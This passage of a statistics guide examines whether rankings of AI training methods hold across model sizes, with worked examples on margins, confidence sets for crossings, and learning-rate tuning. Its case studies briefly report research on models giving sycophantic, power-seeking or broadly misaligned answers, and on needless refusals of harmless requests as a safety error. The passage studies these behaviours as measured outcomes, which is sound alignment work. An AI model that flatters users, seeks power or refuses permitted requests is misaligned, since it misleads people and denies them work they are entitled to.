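If the researcher doesn't name a method in advance, the first condition should use 1.96 instead of 1.64, because either method could turn out to be the stable leader. The table applies the rules with a margin of 2 points.

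| Gap, small size | Gap, target size | Standard error of each | Lower limit, target size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.7 | Stable within the margin |
| +3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.3 | Stable within the margin |
| +3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −3.0 | Undetermined |
| +3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −3.3 | Reversed |

The second and third rows have the same measured gaps. In the second, the data are precise enough to show that any deficit is too small to matter, even though the gaps have different signs. In the third, A could be as much as 3 points behind.

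Showing stability can take fewer seeds than showing a reversal. With σ = 1.5 and a margin of 1 point, ten seeds per method at each size give 80% power if A truly leads by 1 point at both sizes. If the methods are truly tied at both, the same power takes 38 seeds. The test needs no correction for the number of sizes because every size has to pass, but each added size makes it less likely that all of them will.

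In the surgery trial, a margin settled a question that the crossover test left open. Bayman and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior estimate, to calculate the probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other. That probability rose from 16% before the data to 64% after. They then asked about effects large enough to matter to doctors, which they set at about 10 percentage points in either direction. The probability of a crossover that large was effectively zero. The probability that the benefit for men was large enough to matter was 48%, so that question remained uncertain.

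### A method reported as best at five sizes

We can apply the three verdicts to *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies safety training for models that write out their reasoning before answering. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so if all eight answers to a harmful request are unsafe, the model gets no signal about what a safe answer would be. The paper's method, Beacon, adds training on safe reference answers, concentrates on the sampled answers that differ most in reward, and treats harmless requests separately to limit needless refusals.

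Chen and colleagues compared Beacon with other methods on Qwen3 models at five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B parameters. Beacon had the lowest safety error and the highest average reasoning score at every size. The safety error is the average of four rates: harmful answers on three benchmarks and refusals of harmless requests on a fourth. They tabulate the scores for the 4B and 8B models and plot the rest.

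The paper reports no repeated training runs or standard errors, so we can't apply the tests directly, but we can calculate how large σ could be before the result became unconvincing. With one run per method, the standard error of a gap is σ√2, so a lead passes the one-sided test if it exceeds 1.64 × σ√2, or about 2.3σ.

| Rival | Beacon's lead at 4B | Beacon's lead at 8B | Both leads pass if σ is below |
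|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.4 points | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| SafeKey | 15.6 points | 15.5 points | 6.6 points |
| GRPO | 23.3 points | 13.6 points | 5.9 points |

Beacon's lead over GRPO at these two sizes would hold under all but the noisiest training described earlier, so the order is probably stable. The comparison with ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safe answers, is closer. With a margin of 1 point, the verdict would be stable if σ is below about 1.6 points and undetermined otherwise. Published values of σ are both above and below that threshold, so the verdict remains undetermined until someone repeats the training runs. The choice of judge seems to matter less here. At 8B, Beacon led ThinkSafe by 2.6 points with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judge, 3.2 with GPT-6 and 3.0 with human raters.

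If Beacon and ThinkSafe were equal at every size, Beacon would win all five comparisons with a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Five wins are therefore some evidence that the methods differ at one or more sizes. But if Beacon were far ahead at four sizes and tied at the fifth, it would still win all five comparisons about half the time, so the claim that it is better at every size needs a separate test at each one.

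Further down the ranking, two methods did change places, but the verdict for this pair is undetermined. SafeKey, a form of supervised fine-tuning, had a lower safety error than GRPO at 4B (17.3% versus 24.9%) but a higher one at 8B (17.3% versus 15.5%). The two-size test would confirm this reversal only if σ were below 0.8 points, or below 0.4 after correcting for the 28 pairs among the eight trained methods. Nearly all of the difference at 4B comes from one benchmark, StrongREJECT, on which GRPO gave harmful answers 32% of the time and SafeKey 3%. GRPO's lead at 8B also depends on the judge, since human raters put SafeKey ahead by 0.2 points.

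## How many model sizes does a study need?

The number of sizes depends on what the study has to show. Two are enough to show that two methods rank differently at those sizes. Locating the size at which the ranking changes takes at least four. No number of small models can prove which method is ahead at an untested larger size.

| Purpose | Fewest sizes |
|---|---|
| Show that the order differs between two sizes | 2, both tested |
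| Detect that the gap doesn't follow a straight line | 3 |
| Check a fitted line and estimate where the methods change places | 4 or more |
| Prove the order at an untested larger size | No number of smaller sizes is enough |

A straight line always fits the gaps between two methods at two model sizes exactly, so a study with two sizes can't show whether the gap follows a curve. With three sizes, the gaps may not fit a line, but the study can't tell whether the gap really curves or one result is odd. Four sizes give two more observations than are needed to fit a line, which makes some checking possible.

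### The gap as a straight line

The simplest model of a changing gap is a straight line in the logarithm of model size:

gap = a + b × log₁₀(size)

The slope b is the change in the gap, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in size. Suppose a study measures the gap at k sizes, with independent errors and the same standard error s at each. Let x be the logarithm of a size, x̄ the average of the logarithms, and S the sum of their squared distances from x̄. Then

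standard error of the slope = s/√S

standard error of the predicted gap at x* = s√(1/k + (x* − x̄)²/S)

Suppose a study uses models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, with s = 2 points. The logarithms of the sizes are −0.30, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.85, so x̄ is 0.30 and S is 0.705. The standard error of the slope is 2/√0.705, or about 2.4 points per tenfold increase in size. The true slope would have to be about 6.7 points per tenfold increase for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Over a tenfold increase, a slope that large is more than enough to turn a 3-point lead into a 3-point deficit.

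If the researcher moves all the runs to the smallest and largest sizes, 0.5B and 7B, each gap is estimated from twice as many runs and the standard error of the slope falls to 1.7 points. This takes about 25% more compute if a run's compute is proportional to model size. With only two sizes, the study also can't detect a bend, so a reader can't tell from the results whether a line was a sensible model.

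The sizes in between provide only a weak check on whether the gap follows a straight line, though. With gaps measured at 0.5B, 2B and 7B, the distance of the middle gap from the line through the other two has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The middle gap would have to be about 7 points off that line for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Another check is to hold out one size and predict its gap from the gaps at the others, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends for fitted loss curves. Suppose the measured gaps at the four sizes are +6, +4, +1 and −1. A line fitted to the first three predicts −0.9 at 7B, almost exactly the measured −1. But any measured gap between about −7.7 and +6.0 would have been consistent with the prediction, so passing the check is only weak evidence that the line is right.

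### Predicting the gap at a larger size

At 70B, ten times the largest size in the example, the predicted gap has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The four measured gaps do not contribute equally to this prediction:

predicted gap at 70B = 1.45 × gap at 7B + 0.64 × gap at 3B − 0.02 × gap at 1.5B − 1.07 × gap at 0.5B

An error of 1 point in the gap at 7B shifts the prediction by 1.45 points, while the same error at 1.5B hardly changes it. With gaps of +6, +4, +1 and −1 points, the predicted gap is −7.3 points with a 95% interval from −14.8 to +0.2, so a forecast that method B will win by 7 points is still compatible with a tie.

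This calculation assumes that the gap continues along the same line, and that assumption adds more uncertainty than the noise does. In an earlier example, method A's true lead was 5 − 0.5√N points, where N is the size in billions of parameters. The best straight line through the exact gaps at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B misses each of them by less than 0.1 points. But it predicts a lead of 2.9 points at 70B, where the true lead is 0.8, and it predicts that the methods change order at about 220 trillion parameters instead of 100 billion. Running more seeds at these four sizes would mostly make researchers more confident in the wrong forecast.

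Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give a real example of a forecast that depends on an assumption. They compared placing a language model's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, before each processing block ("pre-norm") and after it ("post-norm"). They trained models of 4M, 34M and 134M parameters, fitted curves to the two smaller sizes and checked the curves' predictions against the largest.

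Pre-norm did better over the tested range. When Lourie and colleagues pooled all three sizes and gave each design its own irreducible error (the loss that remains however large the model gets), the curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm. When both designs shared one irreducible error, pre-norm stayed ahead. The two versions predicted the held-out size about equally well, so the data were not enough to determine whether the order would reverse. Lourie and colleagues prefer pre-norm, partly because it was also easier to tune, and they warn against choosing a model by its extrapolated loss alone.

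The noise in such forecasts may also help explain why fitted curves led to no better decisions than a ranking at a single size in the DataDecide experiments.

### Where do the methods change places?

The estimated crossing is the size at which the fitted line reaches zero, so its logarithm is −a/b. With gaps of +6, +4, +1 and −1, the slope is −6.3 points per tenfold increase in size and the estimated crossing is 5.0B parameters.

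The crossing is a ratio of two noisy estimates, with the slope in the denominator. If the slope could be close to zero, the line could reach zero almost anywhere, or never. Franz (2007) points out in *Ratios* that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance. Averaging separate crossings from each seed is therefore unreliable, because one seed with a nearly flat line can dominate the average.

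Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, avoids the division. For each candidate size, the researcher checks whether the fitted gap there differs significantly from zero. The 95% confidence set consists of all sizes at which it does not:

|fitted gap at x| ≤ 1.96 × standard error of the fitted gap at x

The next table applies this to three invented studies at the same four sizes, again with a known standard error of 2 points for each gap.

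| Gaps at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | Slope per tenfold increase | Estimated crossing | 95% Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, +4, +1, −1 | −6.3 | 5.0B | 2.4B to 89B |
| +6, +5, +4, +4 | −1.9 | about 670B | below 0.05B or above 8.6B |
| +3, +2, +0.5, −0.5 | −3.2 | 5.0B | every size |

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) classes these three results as bounded, "exclusive unbounded" and completely unbounded. The confidence set is a bounded interval only if the slope differs significantly from zero, as in the top row. Even in that row, the upper limit is 18 times the estimate.

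In the middle row, the slope isn't significant, so the ranking may never reverse, but A's lead is large enough to rule out a crossing between 0.05B and 8.6B. Each gap in the bottom row is exactly half the corresponding gap in the top row. The estimated crossing is still 5.0B, but the data no longer rule out a crossing at any size. A paper that reports only "the methods cross at about 5B" could have either the top row's data or the bottom row's.

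Franz explains that an unbounded set correctly reflects how little the data constrain the ratio. A common shortcut treats the estimated crossing as roughly normally distributed, which always produces a finite interval. For the top row it gives 1.9B to 13B, which makes the crossing look far better known than it is. Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Reporting a crossing only when its Fieller interval is finite has the same problem.

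Shared test questions can also shift the estimated crossing without changing the slope. If they favored A by 1 point at every size, the crossing in the top row should have been at 3.4B rather than 5.0B.

### The sizes at which one method is reliably ahead

A developer usually needs to know which method to use at a given size, not the exact point where two lines meet. The Johnson–Neyman procedure answers this more directly by solving for the values at which the effect becomes or stops being significant. *CAHOST*, a guide to the procedure, contrasts this with testing the effect at a few arbitrary values.

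When a line is fitted to the gap, this method uses the same equation as Fieller's method, and the reliable ranges are the sizes outside the Fieller set. In the top row of the table, A is reliably ahead below 2.4B, and the order is uncertain from there to 7B. The equation also puts B reliably ahead above 89B, but no model in the study was larger than 7B. *Moderation analysis in two-instance repeated measures designs* repeats the standard advice not to interpret solutions outside the observed range.

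The top row therefore doesn't establish a reversal, even though its slope is significant and its estimated crossing lies inside the tested range. At 7B, the fitted gap is −1.0 point with a standard error of 1.6. In the middle row, A is reliably ahead at every tested size, and in the bottom row, neither method is reliably ahead at any tested size.

The cutoff of 1.96 applies to one model size at a time. A 95% guarantee that covers the whole line at once requires a cutoff of 2.45. With that cutoff, the range in which A is reliably ahead in the top row ends at 2.0B instead of 2.4B.

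### Dividing a budget between sizes and seeds

Large runs cost more, so giving every size the same number of seeds is rarely the most efficient plan. Suppose the result of interest is a weighted sum of gaps, like the prediction at 70B above. If the run-to-run standard deviation is the same at every size, the noise is smallest for a given budget when

number of seeds at a size ∝ |weight of that size| / √(cost of one run)

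If one model size needs 14 times as much compute per run as another and has the same weight, it should get about a quarter as many seeds, though it will still use most of the compute.

For example, suppose the run-to-run standard deviation is 2 points and the compute for a run is proportional to model size. Two seeds per method at each of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B then give the standard error of 2 points assumed above. Five seeds per method at 0.5B and three at 7B use slightly less compute in total and reduce the standard error of the prediction at 70B from 3.8 to 3.3 points. This improvement is small and requires dropping both middle sizes, so it seems better to keep at least one of them.

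Lourie and colleagues derive a similar rule for dividing runs among sizes when the error comes from imperfect tuning instead of seeds. In their example, four equally spaced sizes are used to predict the next one up. An error at the largest of the four affects the prediction at full strength, errors at the smallest and third-smallest affect it at half strength, and an error at the second-smallest has no effect. The best plan has the most runs at the smallest size but uses the most compute at the largest. They leave testing the plan to future work. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) chooses runs one at a time, using the results so far to decide how to allocate the remaining budget.

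These rules all minimize the error of a forecast, but some of the compute could instead go to runs at the target size. In the same example, one run of each method at 70B takes almost three times as much compute as the whole four-size study and measures the gap there with a standard error of 2.8 points. Using that larger amount of compute for runs at 0.5B and 7B would predict the gap with a standard error of only 1.9 points. But if A's true lead were 5 − 0.5√N, the straight line would also be wrong by 2 points, which would cancel the advantage. Runs at the target size give a less precise estimate for the same compute, but that estimate does not depend on the shape of the trend.

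If the study does include the target size, running more seeds on the small model can still save some compute. In the earlier example with true gaps of +1 and −1, the two-size test could use either 38 seeds per method at each size, or 100 at the small size and 28 at the target. With sizes of 0.5B and 70B, the second plan uses about a quarter less compute.

### How many models do scaling laws need?

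Most practical advice on how many model sizes to use comes from research on scaling laws for pretraining loss. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected results for 485 pretrained models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. For each model family, they predicted the largest model's loss from subsets of the other models.

They concluded that five models are "a safe bet" and that more would make the prediction more robust. Models closer in size to the target usually helped, but the benefit was neither strong nor consistent. Several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one because one unlucky run could distort the fit. For instance, adding Pythia's 2.8B model could make predictions worse, and cross-validation on the smaller models didn't identify it as unusual.

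Choshen and colleagues recommend training models of more sizes instead of repeating the same size with new seeds. This makes sense for forecasting a smooth loss curve, where each new size also averages out some of the seed noise. It's less suitable for detecting a rank reversal, which has to be established at particular sizes. Without repeated seeds, a researcher can't tell whether the gap between methods at one size lies off the fitted line because of noise or because the line is wrong.

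The precision they consider achievable is also too low for many comparisons of methods. The best predictions were typically off by about 4%, close to the variation of up to 3.5% between seeds. They note that such errors may overstate the problem when researchers compare two candidates, because both laws can be wrong in the same direction. The questions they left open include how best to space the sizes and how to fit a law directly to the difference between two candidates, which a study of reversals needs to do.

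### A preregistered study with seven sizes

Canale planned its measurement of trends with model size in unusual detail, but one of its main results was still inconclusive. It measures how much effort one alignment method needs at each size rather than comparing methods. The same arithmetic applies, though, because its central quantity is the slope of a fitted line.

The effort B needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target is assumed to follow B = a × N^α, where N is the number of parameters. A plot of log B against log N is then a straight line with slope α. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than model size.

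Canale's precision analysis gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for α, assuming sizes evenly spaced on a log scale. The spread of the natural logarithm of B around the line, σ, is estimated from the fit itself, so the calculation uses Student's t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are sizes. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) likewise subtracts the number of fitted parameters when it calculates intervals for extrapolated scores. The table shows the half-widths for a 100-fold range of sizes. Canale reports those for five and seven sizes, and the other two follow from the same formula.

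| Sizes | Student's t cutoff | Half-width of the interval for α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 3.9σ |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1.25σ |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.87σ |
| 7 | 2.6 | 0.63σ |

Going from three sizes to five narrows the interval by a factor of more than four, while going from five to seven narrows it by only a quarter more. This supports the rule of thumb of using five models when the noise must be estimated from the fit. To compare two methods, a researcher would fit the logarithm of the ratio of their efforts. If the two methods' errors are independent and equally large, the half-widths in the table increase by a factor of √2.

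Canale's decision rule has a margin of 0.1 around an exponent of 1:

- Scaling helps if the whole interval lies below 0.9.
- Alignment keeps pace if the whole interval lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
- "Alignment debt" accumulates if the whole interval lies above 1.1.
- Otherwise the result is undetermined.

To get a half-width as small as the margin, a study would have to measure the effort at each size to within about 11% to 19%, depending on the number and range of sizes.

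Canale applied a reduced version of this plan to seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. In an experiment on sycophancy, each test question followed a description of a person and their view, and Canale trained each model to answer as it would have without the description. Effort was the amount of training needed to bring the model's rate of agreement with the person down to 55% or less. Canale trained three seeds at each size up to 32B but only one at 72B.

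The estimated exponent was 0.89, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.27 after correcting for the study's five analyses. That interval includes values from all three definite categories, so the result was undetermined. Because the estimate was so close to the boundary, concluding that scaling helps would have required a half-width below 0.01.

The single run at 72B also made the effort appear to rise steeply at the largest size, because it needed between 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. After seeing this, Canale trained two more seeds at 72B, and each needed only 128 to 256 examples. The exponent fell to 0.83, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.15, so the verdict did not change. But the exponent fitted only to models of 7B and above fell from 1.22 to 0.93. Canale kept the original analysis as the official result because the decision to add seeds came after the results were known. The two extra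 runs took 13.9 GPU-hours, about a fifth as many as the 67 planned runs combined.

The choice of test questions was another source of error, which adding seeds or model sizes could not remove. The 2,000 sycophancy test items came from only 55 distinct questions, which all the models shared. When Canale allowed for the choice of questions, the interval widened to 0.30–1.49.

Seven sizes were enough for the study to detect curvature in another experiment, which trained models not to give power-seeking and similar answers. The exponent over all sizes was 0.48, with a corrected interval from 0.30 to 0.65, so scaling helps under the rule. But a test for curvature was significant, and the exponent was 0.71 when Canale fitted only the models of 3B and above. A single slope described the whole range reasonably well but understated the growth among the larger models.

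A short series of model sizes can leave a trend undetected, as Canale's separate analysis of Pythia text classifiers shows. It estimated how the compute needed to make the classifiers resist adversarial attacks grows with model size. Eight sizes gave an exponent of 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The four smallest sizes alone gave 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the compute grew at all. The four smallest did offer a fairer comparison between sizes, because they all received the same number of training rounds, while the larger models received fewer.

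## Can unequal tuning at different sizes produce a false reversal?

Unequal tuning at different sizes can produce a false reversal. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, is the most influential hyperparameter (a setting researchers choose before training). A rate that is too low leaves the model undertrained, and one that is too high makes training unstable. If two methods need different learning rates, and those rates shift as models grow, a single shared rate can suit method A at the small size and method B at the target size.

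### How a shared learning rate changes the order

In this invented example, A's best score is 2 percentage points above B's at both sizes. Each method loses 4 points if its learning rate is about three times too high or too low, and 16 points if it is ten times too high or too low.

| Learning rate | A, small size | B, small size | Gap | A, target size | B, target size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
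| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 46 | 32 | +14 | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 44 | +6 | 66 | 68 | −2 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 46 | 48 | −2 | 54 | 64 | −10 |
| Best rate for each method | 50 | 48 | +2 | 70 | 68 | +2 |

A researcher who uses 10⁻⁶ at both sizes sees A's 6-point lead turn into a 2-point deficit. With 3 × 10⁻⁶, B wins at both sizes, so the order looks stable but is wrong at both.

Each column of scores is a parabola in x, the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate, with a curvature c of 16. If both methods have the same curvature,

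measured gap = true gap + 2c(a − b)(x − m)

where a and b are the logarithms of A's and B's best rates, and m is the midpoint between them. The distortion disappears only if the methods share a best rate or the chosen rate happens to lie at the midpoint. In the example, a − b is −0.5 at both sizes. The rate of 10⁻⁶ is 0.25 below the midpoint at the small size and 0.25 above it at the target size, which adds 4 points to A's lead and then subtracts 4. The same distortion can also hide a real reversal. Extra seeds don't help, because every seed uses the same unsuitable rate.

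Methods often need different learning rates. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. On models from 0.6B to 13B parameters, the versions worked best at different ranges of learning rates, in one case ten times apart. This is partly because some versions start training where the loss curves more sharply, which calls for smaller steps. Once each version had a suitable rate, their best scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. But 46 of the 64 earlier papers that Lee and colleagues checked presented results at a single fixed learning rate.

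Whether fine-tuning is full or low-rank matters even more. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA typically uses learning rates 10 to 100 times higher than full fine-tuning. A study that switches from full to low-rank fine-tuning at its largest model size, as Li's comparison of SFT, DPO and SimPO did at 7B, therefore needs a new learning-rate search at that size.

### Fixed recipe or tuned methods?

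With the learning rate fixed at 10⁻⁶, the reversal in the example is real in one sense. Anyone who trains at that rate should choose A at the small size and B at the target size. The reversal is false only as a claim about what each method can achieve with its own best rate. Both questions are legitimate:

- Which method wins under a fixed recipe? This matters to a developer who will use published settings and can't afford a search at the target size.
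- Which method wins when each is tuned? This matters to a developer who will adjust the settings for whichever method is chosen.

Wang and colleagues argue that the second question is the right one for pretraining data. At large AI companies, a data team typically compares candidate datasets with identical training settings, then passes the winner to a training team that tunes the settings for that dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore define the best dataset as the one with the lowest loss after tuning.

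They also point out that the DataDecide experiments used one training configuration for every data recipe. The 80% decision accuracy from those experiments therefore applies to the fixed-recipe question, and might have been different if the researchers had tuned each 1B model.

### A small change of rate can flip an order

Wang and colleagues reversed the ranking of two datasets at a single model size by changing the learning rate. They trained a 125M model on the public dataset DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates, using two similar learning rates that practitioners could plausibly choose. At the lower rate, the original dataset gave better validation loss (the error on text held out from training) and better average accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures. Each result was an average over three seeds.

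An approximation for a single training step suggests why this happens. If η is the learning rate,

change in validation loss ≈ −η × (alignment) + (η²/2) × (curvature term)

The alignment measures how well a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation data. It almost entirely determines which dataset is better when the learning rate is very low, but at ordinary rates the curvature term can outweigh a small difference in alignment and reverse the order.

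This led Wang and colleagues to train the small models at a low learning rate. They tested 23 data recipes and compared how the small models ranked them with how larger models did, tuning the larger models separately for each recipe with equal budgets. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between three kinds of small model and a larger GPT-2 model was below 0.75. The correlation rose above 0.92 when the small models' learning rate was low enough. Between a 125M model and a 1B model, it exceeded 0.95 after they cut the small model's learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ (the paper gives both figures).

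These results concern pretraining data, and applying the same remedy to alignment methods would be risky. All 23 recipes use the same training objective, so a low learning rate means much the same thing for each. SFT and DPO have different objectives, and the size of DPO's updates also depends on β, a setting that controls how strongly it responds to preferences. A very low rate might also leave both models so close to their starting point that a behavioral test could not distinguish them.

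In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they compared optimizers, the rules that turn training errors into parameter updates. In a 520M-parameter model, doubling one optimizer's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over another. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers train models up to twice as fast as the standard one, AdamW, but the team got a twofold speedup by tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe.

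The best alternatives were at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2B parameters. A fitted curve predicts that Muon, one of the fastest at small sizes, would end up slightly worse than AdamW at 7B. Careful tuning therefore removed most of the claimed advantage, but what remained still depended on model size, and the ranking may truly reverse beyond the tested range.

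### Small models are harder to tune

Giving every model size the same number of trials doesn't tune every size equally well. Lourie and colleagues trained small language models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and looked for a scaling law in the best results at each size. With 4 configurations per size, they saw no law. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit one reliably. A law appeared with 64 configurations, but estimating it accurately took 256.

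The reason is that good settings are rarer in small models. At 4M parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable error, compared with 28.1% at 134M. If a share p of configurations is good enough, the chance of finding at least one in n random trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Random trials | Chance of a near-best result, 4M | Chance of a near-best result, 134M |
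|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99% |
| 37 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Suppose method A is hard to tune in small models but easy in large ones, and method B is easy to tune in both. With four tuning trials per method at each size, A will usually be undertuned in the small models and well tuned in the large ones. A can then seem to overtake B as models grow, even if A is better at both sizes when both methods are well tuned.

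The smallest models need the most trials, but each trial also takes the least compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one training run at 1B parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134M, 1,024 at 34M or 65,536 at 4M, if training data grows in proportion to model size. These figures are for pretraining, and fine-tuning could need a quite different number of trials.

Forecasts far beyond the tested sizes can be unreliable even when tuning at those sizes is thorough. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs at sizes from 4M to 34M. The curves agreed well near those sizes but diverged farther out, because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible error. Comparing two methods far beyond the tested sizes mostly means comparing two of these unstable estimates.

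Their study of normalization layers shows how tuning difficulty can affect a ranking. Post-norm did worse than pre-norm over the tested sizes and was also harder to tune. Its good configurations were rarer, and a second cluster of poor results persisted as the models grew. Lourie and colleagues gave post-norm about four times as many trials as pre-norm at 4M and 34M, so a larger search does not explain pre-norm's lead. They note that post-norm's fit could still benefit from more tuning, but they consider a design worse in practice if researchers can't find good settings for it.

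### An alignment method tuned at one size

Inoculation midtraining, an alignment method, worked best at the one model size where its developers had tuned it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used it to try to keep a model from becoming broadly unsafe after fine-tuning on data that contains some unsafe behavior. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the model on synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a context marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with that word in the prompt, and tested it without the word.

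At 120B parameters, the method reduced the rate of harmful answers to questions like those in the fine-tuning data from 49% to 21%. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rate fell from 41% to 17%. The comparison model received the same prompts but no special documents.

O'Brien and colleagues optimized the type and amount of training data only for the 120B model, where the method beat doing nothing. At 30B, the method was not consistently effective. At 550B, it clearly reduced misalignment on the broader tests but not on questions like those in the fine-tuning data. They conclude that the 120B settings don't necessarily transfer to other sizes, so the apparent loss of most of the method's advantage at 30B and 550B may reflect unequal tuning.

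In a separate experiment at 120B, O'Brien and colleagues varied the amount of data from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The smallest amount had little effect, and 300 million tokens worked best. With 1.8 billion, the rate on questions like those in the fine-tuning data rose from 26% to 38%. If the best amount is different at 30B or 550B, using the same amount at every size could explain the weaker results there.

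The experiments don't show that unequal tuning caused the reversal, because nobody repeated the search at those sizes. Model size itself could also be responsible. Repeating the data experiment at 30B would take relatively little compute and would be a way to find out.

### Preference methods under a common recipe

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned several alignment methods separately at each size. They compared eight methods that, like DPO, learn directly from preferred and rejected answers. Some originally combined this step with SFT, and some had no β setting. The researchers gave every method a separate SFT stage and a β, then searched over β and the learning rate.

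On a summarization task with a 3B model, tuning β raised the win rate of one method, ASFT, by 43.4 points to 87.2%. The other seven methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%. A comparison that left ASFT at its default β would have found a much larger gap, mostly due to that one setting.

The best learning rate also changed with model size for some methods. In experiments on mathematics, IPO, APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and NCA did best at the highest of four learning rates with a 7B model, but at the lowest with a 14B model. ASFT's best rate was higher at 14B than at 7B, while ORPO and SimPO did best at the lowest rate with both models. Reusing the 7B rates at 14B would therefore have disadvantaged only some methods, which could produce a false reversal.

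The next table gives results for general instruction following. The score is the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Method | Type | Best score, 3B | Best score, 8B | Average of top three configurations, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 |
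| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 |

At 3B, all eight methods are within 1.1 points of each other, and pairwise methods lead pointwise methods by 0.5 points on average. At 8B, that lead grows to 5.1 points. This is an interaction without a reversal, and it remained after tuning. Pairwise methods train only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, while pointwise methods push each score up or down separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use some of the model's capacity to shift both scores together, which doesn't help rank the answers.

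Within each group, the differences remain small and the order is unreliable. Kendall's tau between the 3B and 8B rankings is 0.21, because 11 of the 28 pairs change order. None of those 11 would pass the two-size test, even if we count only the reported evaluation error and ignore variation between seeds. A developer who chose DPO because it won at 3B would lose 1.4 points at 8B, though that loss could be noise.

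ORPO's first place at 8B also depends on a single configuration. If we rank the methods by the average of their three best configurations, ORPO falls to fourth. Every pairwise method has a higher average than every pointwise method, so the pairwise group's lead does not depend on one lucky run.

In the mathematics experiments at 14B, seven of the eight methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so their best rates may be lower still. The comparison is fair in that every method had the same four rates, but it may not show the best result each could achieve.

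### What to hold equal and what to tune

For the question of which method wins when tuned, a study of two alignment methods should treat its settings in three ways:

- Hold equal for both methods: the starting model, the source of the training data, the choice of full or low-rank fine-tuning, the validation questions, and the rule for selecting the best configuration.
- Tune for each method at each size: the learning rate, the method's own strength setting (such as β), and the amount of any extra data that the method adds.
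- Tune at small sizes and then carry over: settings that small experiments show to have a stable optimum.

Wen and colleagues give a rule for deciding which hyperparameters can keep the same value across model sizes and training lengths. They first tuned every hyperparameter in six combinations of size and length. They stopped tuning a hyperparameter if one value allowed nearly the lowest loss in all six. The learning rate failed this check for all ten optimizers they list. For the hyperparameters that failed, they fitted a formula that predicts the best value from model size and training length. A full search with AdamW at 1.2B parameters lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared with the predicted values.

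*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) saved compute by keeping most of the best settings from a 124M model and retuning only a few, including the learning rate, at larger sizes. This is reasonable if the other settings are stable across sizes, but confirming that would require checking some of them on the larger models.

The tuning budget is easiest to count as the number of trials (complete training runs with different settings) for each method at each size. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends that papers report this number, the values tried, the selection rule, and whether every method had the same budget. The count should include tuning inherited from earlier work. If a new method's developers tried 100 configurations and then ran a rival at its published defaults, the budgets were not equal.

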